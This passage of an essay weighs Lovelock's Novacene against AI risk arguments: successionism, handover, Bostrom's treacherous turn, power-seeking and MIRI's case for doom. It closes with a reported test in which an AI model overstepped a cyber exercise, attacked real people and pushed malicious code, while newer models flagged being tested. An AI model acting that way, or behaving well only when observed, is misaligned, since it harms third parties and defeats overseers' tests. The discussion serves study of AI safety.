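Lovelock left little room for such a decision. Meehan Crist, reviewing *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, called it "locked into a Darwinian form of fatalism". If steam engines, carbon emissions and cyborgs are all products of evolution, nobody seems responsible for them. Crist objected that this hides the suffering that a fairly small part of humanity has inflicted on everyone else, and "leaves no room for justice". Chivers similarly objected that how AI turns out depends on what people build, and that treating the result as inevitable means giving up the attempt to improve it.

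The charge of fatalism fits the book's larger story, but Lovelock was not consistently fatalistic. He called the reluctance to use nuclear power "auto-genocide", and he warned leaders against autonomous weapons. Both remarks assume that people can choose differently. But when discussing the cyborgs, he did not ask who would build the first ones, for whose benefit, or whether anyone else would have a say.

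Environmentalists who are tired of humanity and technologists who want to surpass it can both come to welcome its end. In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, the critic Adam Kirsch pairs "Anthropocene anti-humanism", which sees our disappearance as just punishment for destroying nature, with transhumanism. Kirsch thinks they differ most over whether the universe can be meaningful without consciousness. Anti-humanists believe it can, while transhumanists believe it needs minds, though not human ones. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Kirsch's book and one other, calls the symmetry between the two false.

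Lovelock was a hero to many environmentalists, but he was not an anti-humanist in Kirsch's sense, because he refused to condemn the Anthropocene and greeted the knowledge it had produced with a "shout of joy". He was closer to the transhumanists. He expected machines to inherit the Earth, and he shared the transhumanists' idea of what matters, because he wanted the cosmos to know itself. But he did not share their programme. He showed no wish to upload himself or to escape from nature, and he thought of the cyborgs as part of nature.

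### Musk's bootloader

In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, opens with that tweet and treats being that bootloader as a possible purpose for humanity.

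On 5 October 2026 Musk appeared to agree, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus, for example, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the post as a new version of Musk's old warning and adds that he remained concerned about AI safety.

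His position looked different again in a Tablet magazine interview released on 1 December. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), presents him as still on "team human" and recalls his break with the Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a speciesist. According to 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), he declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader because digital superintelligence has yet to prove reliable, whereas humans have survived on Earth for a long time. He wants people to remain as civilisation's backup. The October post counts spreading superintelligence as success but doesn't say that humans should disappear afterwards. The reason he gave in December for keeping them was practical, though, and would weaken if the machines did prove reliable.

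### Handover

Many people who want humanity to survive still expect it to give up control to AI. In such a handover, AI directs the future and humans go on living under it. Successionists don't insist that humans survive, so someone who supports a handover can regard the successionist goal as a disaster.

In 2026 the research group Forethought published an argument for handing off to AIs that reflect on moral questions. Its main reasons are that such AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, make better decisions, and cope better with the speed of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of handover in *Against Against Handover*. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

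In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence, when most of humanity would get to consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards. People might live in comfort but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. Torres adds that since most people don't want AI to run the world, an attempt to hand over control could start a conflict long before any utopia arrived.

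Alexander's condition answers part of this, because an AI that was really aligned would care about what people want, including their wish to govern themselves, and might decline some of the power. But the condition has to hold before the handover, since humans could not take the power back if they had made a mistake. A further difficulty is that Forethought's proposal calls for AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. Faggella's case for a worthy successor is a moral argument, and if the AIs accepted it, the handover could turn into a succession.

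Lovelock's first stage, with its "peaceful retirement" for humans, looks more like handover than successionism. But supporters of handover want people to choose the AI, check its values and then give it power, whereas Lovelock's cyborgs outgrow us. Later, when organic Gaia dies, the cyborgs replace us, though Lovelock predicted this without urging anyone to bring it about. Teslo's question about consent never comes up in his account because the humans have nothing to decide.

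## Whether mutual need would keep the peace

Humans have nothing to decide in the Novacene, so they are safe only while the cyborgs have a reason to keep them. Lovelock thought the climate gave the cyborgs one. Three claims in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* bear on whether such a peace would last, though Bostrom wrote the book five years before *Novacene* and was not answering Lovelock.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that minds could exist with almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips might understand human morality well, since that would help it predict people, and still not care about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, accepts that such a mind could exist but doubts that training on human writing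 would produce one by accident. He compares it to a brilliant person who cares mostly about heroin, and says that someone has usually made an effort to create such a large mismatch between intelligence and goals.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement of the claim, in which these means make an agent more likely to succeed across many goals and situations. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for cancer drugs will both do better if they stay switched on and get more energy and materials, even if neither fears death or enjoys power.

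Bostrom's third claim is that an AI with goals people dislike has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would shut it down if it revealed those goals. Once it is strong enough, it can stop cooperating, which he called the treacherous turn. A friendly AI would also cooperate, so the makers of a weak AI can't tell from its good conduct which kind they have.

Bostrom concluded that people must get an AI's goals right before it becomes powerful. He has since paid more attention to the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he still thinks that building superintelligence could kill everyone, but he compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that on many assumptions they should develop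 the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

### Where the two arguments meet

Lovelock's argument doesn't require the cyborgs to be kind, so orthogonality alone does not refute it. A paperclip maker that would corrode at 50°C would also have reason to keep the planet cool. Instrumental convergence supports his argument, since it implies that cyborgs with almost any goal will try to survive and therefore protect whatever keeps them alive.

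But an agent that values something only as a means will give it up once it finds a more efficient one. Cities fed and stabled huge numbers of working horses until motor vehicles could do the work for less money. The number of horses then collapsed, although nobody had become hostile to them.

The peace Lovelock expects could end as cooperation does in a treacherous turn, except that the cyborgs wouldn't have to deceive anyone. They could cooperate openly while they needed us and stop when they didn't. His case therefore depends on what the cyborgs need and for how long.

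### Heat and its remedies

Lovelock's cyborgs are vulnerable to heat largely because the Earth's oceans would make a hotter planet corrosive. Chivers, in UnHerd, asks why such powerful beings would leave the planet that way when they might clear away the warm atmosphere or turn the whole Earth into memory banks and processors.

Lovelock could reply that lifting the atmosphere into space would take an enormous amount of energy, roughly as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in 60 years, even with perfectly efficient machines. The first cyborgs couldn't do that, so they would be vulnerable. But 60 years is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of years that Lovelock thought the Earth had left, and he expected the cyborgs to change its chemistry to suit themselves anyway.

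Even if the cyborgs need a cool planet, they might not need plants to cool it. Lovelock suggested mirrors in an interview, and in the book he imagined "huge transmitters sited at the poles" sending junk mail, advertisements and misinformation into space. He was joking about the content, but radio waves do carry energy away from the Earth. To offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the transmitters would have to emit about 100 times as much power as humanity now uses, and draw it from sunlight that would otherwise heat the Earth. According to The Economist, Lovelock thought the cyborgs would probably use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving organic life.

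Plants have the advantage of already existing. They build and repair themselves using sunlight, and they belong to a system that has worked for billions of years. It is also hard to know which parts of that system matter. In the London Review of Books, Crist gives the example of whales, which feed in the deep ocean and release nutrients near the surface. The nutrients feed drifting algae, which take carbon from the air, and some of that carbon sinks when the algae die. An engineer who didn't understand all such links would be unwise to remove any of them. The cyborgs therefore have a good reason to keep the living world until they have tested a substitute, but not for ever.

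### What humans contribute

The cyborgs' need for plants doesn't extend to people. Crist finds it "not at all clear" that humans are necessary for controlling the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us around out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Gaia theory supports this doubt. Appleyard writes, "Without us, Gaia would carry on," and life regulated the planet for billions of years before humans appeared.

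Lovelock answered that humans contribute intelligence. But the cyborgs will have far more of it than we do, so it is odd that they would need ours. Crist also points out that humans now shape the planet more than any other organism, and are making it less suitable for much of life. A cyborg that cared only about the temperature might regard people as the problem.

A stronger reason to expect peace is that early cyborgs would need people to run their mines, power stations and chip factories. For a while, this would protect humans much more reliably than a shared need for a cool planet. But Lovelock defined cyborgs as self-sufficient, so by the time they fit his definition, they would no longer need this help.

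People could also become less necessary long before then. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that humans can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence, even if no AI gains control. They cite work by Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences as AI spreads through them.

Lovelock might still say that cautious cyborgs would keep humans in case we turn out to matter to the system. But that would protect only some of us, just as Kew Gardens can preserve a plant species without keeping every specimen.

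### Acting on a shared interest

Lovelock also assumed that the cyborgs would act on their interest in a cool planet once they understood it. In Daisyworld, a white daisy cools its own patch of ground when the star is hot, so what helps the planet also helps the daisy. But a cyborg that cleared a forest to make room for more computers might get all the benefit and share the damage with everyone else. Humans have known for decades that burning fossil fuels harms them, yet they continue to do it, partly for this reason.

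Minds 10,000 times faster than ours might be much better at making and enforcing agreements, or a single system might run the whole planet without rivals. Either would make it easier to protect the living world, but also easier to replace it.

### The Sun's timetable

If the Sun brightens steadily at the rate Lovelock gave, 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years, then over the century he allowed for the Novacene its output will rise by

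0.20 × 100 / 3,500,000,000 ≈ 0.000000006,

or about six parts in a billion. Before any feedbacks, this would warm the Earth by less than a millionth of a degree. To a mind working 10,000 times faster than ours, the century would feel like a million years, so the danger would seem even more remote.

This calculation covers only the Sun's extra brightening, though. On Lovelock's account, life is already holding down a temperature that would otherwise have reached 50°C. If the cyborgs suddenly destroyed life, the planet would warm even before the Sun brightened further, because plants and soils hold more carbon than the atmosphere does, and much of it would return to the air as they decayed. So the cyborgs have a strong reason not to destroy the living world quickly, but they have plenty of time to replace it carefully.

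Lovelock also named nearer dangers, which could matter within a century. The Economist reports that he worried about a severe volcanic eruption as well as climate change, and thought a cooler planet would withstand such shocks better. But urgency favours quick remedies. Forests take decades to grow, so cyborgs worried about the next ten years would presumably build mirrors. They would also want people to stop causing the present warming, which they could achieve without keeping many people.

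Appleyard writes that the warming problem will likely have been solved by the end of the Novacene, and that what follows need not be catastrophic for humans. But solving it would also remove the main reason Lovelock gave for the cyborgs to keep us.

### Evolution as protector or threat

Lovelock also had a more general trust in evolution. "This isn't a takeover of the world; it's an evolution," he told Appleyard. When mammals appeared, he said, the things that existed before them continued to exist. That is true of life in general, but not of every species. Plants survived because mammals can't live without them, but many large animals died out after humans arrived.

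Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety draws the opposite lesson from evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection will act on AIs because they vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. Companies and armies will adopt whichever AIs perform best. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an AI that must never break the law, so it will tend to outcompete it. Over many generations, he expects the most influential AIs to be selfish, meaning that they will spread themselves with little regard for humans, even if no developer wanted this.

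Lovelock admired AlphaZero. Hendrycks cites it as one example of a trend away from programs whose rules people could read and towards systems they can steer but don't fully understand.

Hendrycks thinks mutual benefit could keep AIs cooperating with each other, but with humans only while the two have similar abilities and humans have something to offer. People, for example, cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. He also thinks selection would favour AIs that don't depend heavily on us. This is a serious problem for Lovelock, who expects peace because cyborgs would need organic life. A cyborg that could survive without it would have more places to live and fewer things to protect, so its kind would probably spread.

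But the argument depends on competition. It would be much weaker if one AI had no rivals, or if cyborgs controlled their own design as closely as Lovelock imagined when he wrote of "intentional selection".

Torres argues that posthumans would have no reason to keep a species that had become useless to them. People do keep some useless species, in zoos and nature reserves, and a being with the resources of a solar system would lose little by sparing one planet. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical look back at Bostrom's book, suggests that a curious superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab" while it mined the asteroids. But it would have to care about people, or at least find them interesting. Orthogonality does count against Lovelock here, because once the cyborgs no longer need us, our survival depends on what they ultimately want, and their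 intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will want to keep us.

### How much power would an AI seek?

Some philosophers think that Bostrom's followers have made too much of instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore seek power.
3. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

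The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support the first. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might also have several goals that limit one another. It could be slightly misaligned, for instance by caring too much about people drinking green tea, and still be unwilling to disempower humanity.

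*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that its predictions are limited. In many situations no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others, so the theory is little help in predicting what the agent will do. It becomes more useful when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, as Lovelock's cyborgs would.

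Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have some sympathy with the sceptics. They report the philosopher Gallow's argument that some of the traditional reasoning may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. They also accept that nations seek power without always destroying one another. But nations are restrained partly by fear of retaliation, which requires some balance of strength, and humans could hardly deter a vastly more powerful AI. The three add that an AI would have more reason to seize power if people kept replacing it, taking the products of its work and frustrating its goals. This slightly favours Lovelock's view, because his cyborgs run their own lives and would have less to resent.

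If Thorstad is right, humans are more likely to survive, but that doesn't support Lovelock's theory that mutual need would keep the peace. An AI's scruples would protect us whether or not it needed us. Lovelock's cyborgs could also be dangerous without craving power, because they would already run the planet and could kill us by changing the air and water to suit themselves.

### The case for expecting disaster

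Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the danger is much greater, a view they set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2026 interview with Soares, presents him as still holding that view. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers their case less settled than the book's title suggests.

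MIRI's *The Problem* argues that solving long, difficult problems is almost the same as pursuing a goal persistently. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever its opponent gets in the way, even though it has no feelings about the opponent. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a goal in the real world would treat people who tried to stop or alter it as obstacles. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

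On this view, even a temporary period of mutual need might help humans little, because the AI could go from human ability to superintelligence very quickly. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *The problem*, objected that the case relies too much on a fast takeoff. A slower one would give researchers longer to study AIs near the human level, and those AIs would need human workers in the meantime.

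MIRI also disputes the kind of evidence that reassures Thorstad. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI argues that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values, and can behave "in docile ways when convenient".

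### What a model says and what it does

A recent test supports MIRI on this narrow point. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. No harm resulted.

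AISI then replayed the situation in simulation and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often called such attacks harmful when asked. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes similar results in other companies' models. So Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a model would do when it has a task to finish.

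The test shows much less about superintelligence. The model acted recklessly, but it was pursuing a task that people had given it, not planning to take power. Its cyber safeguards were switched off, and it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

Newer models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes this disagreement important, because an AI that behaved well only under observation would look safe in every test it recognised. The replays cannot show whether needing people would restrain an AI, because the model did not depend on the people it attacked.
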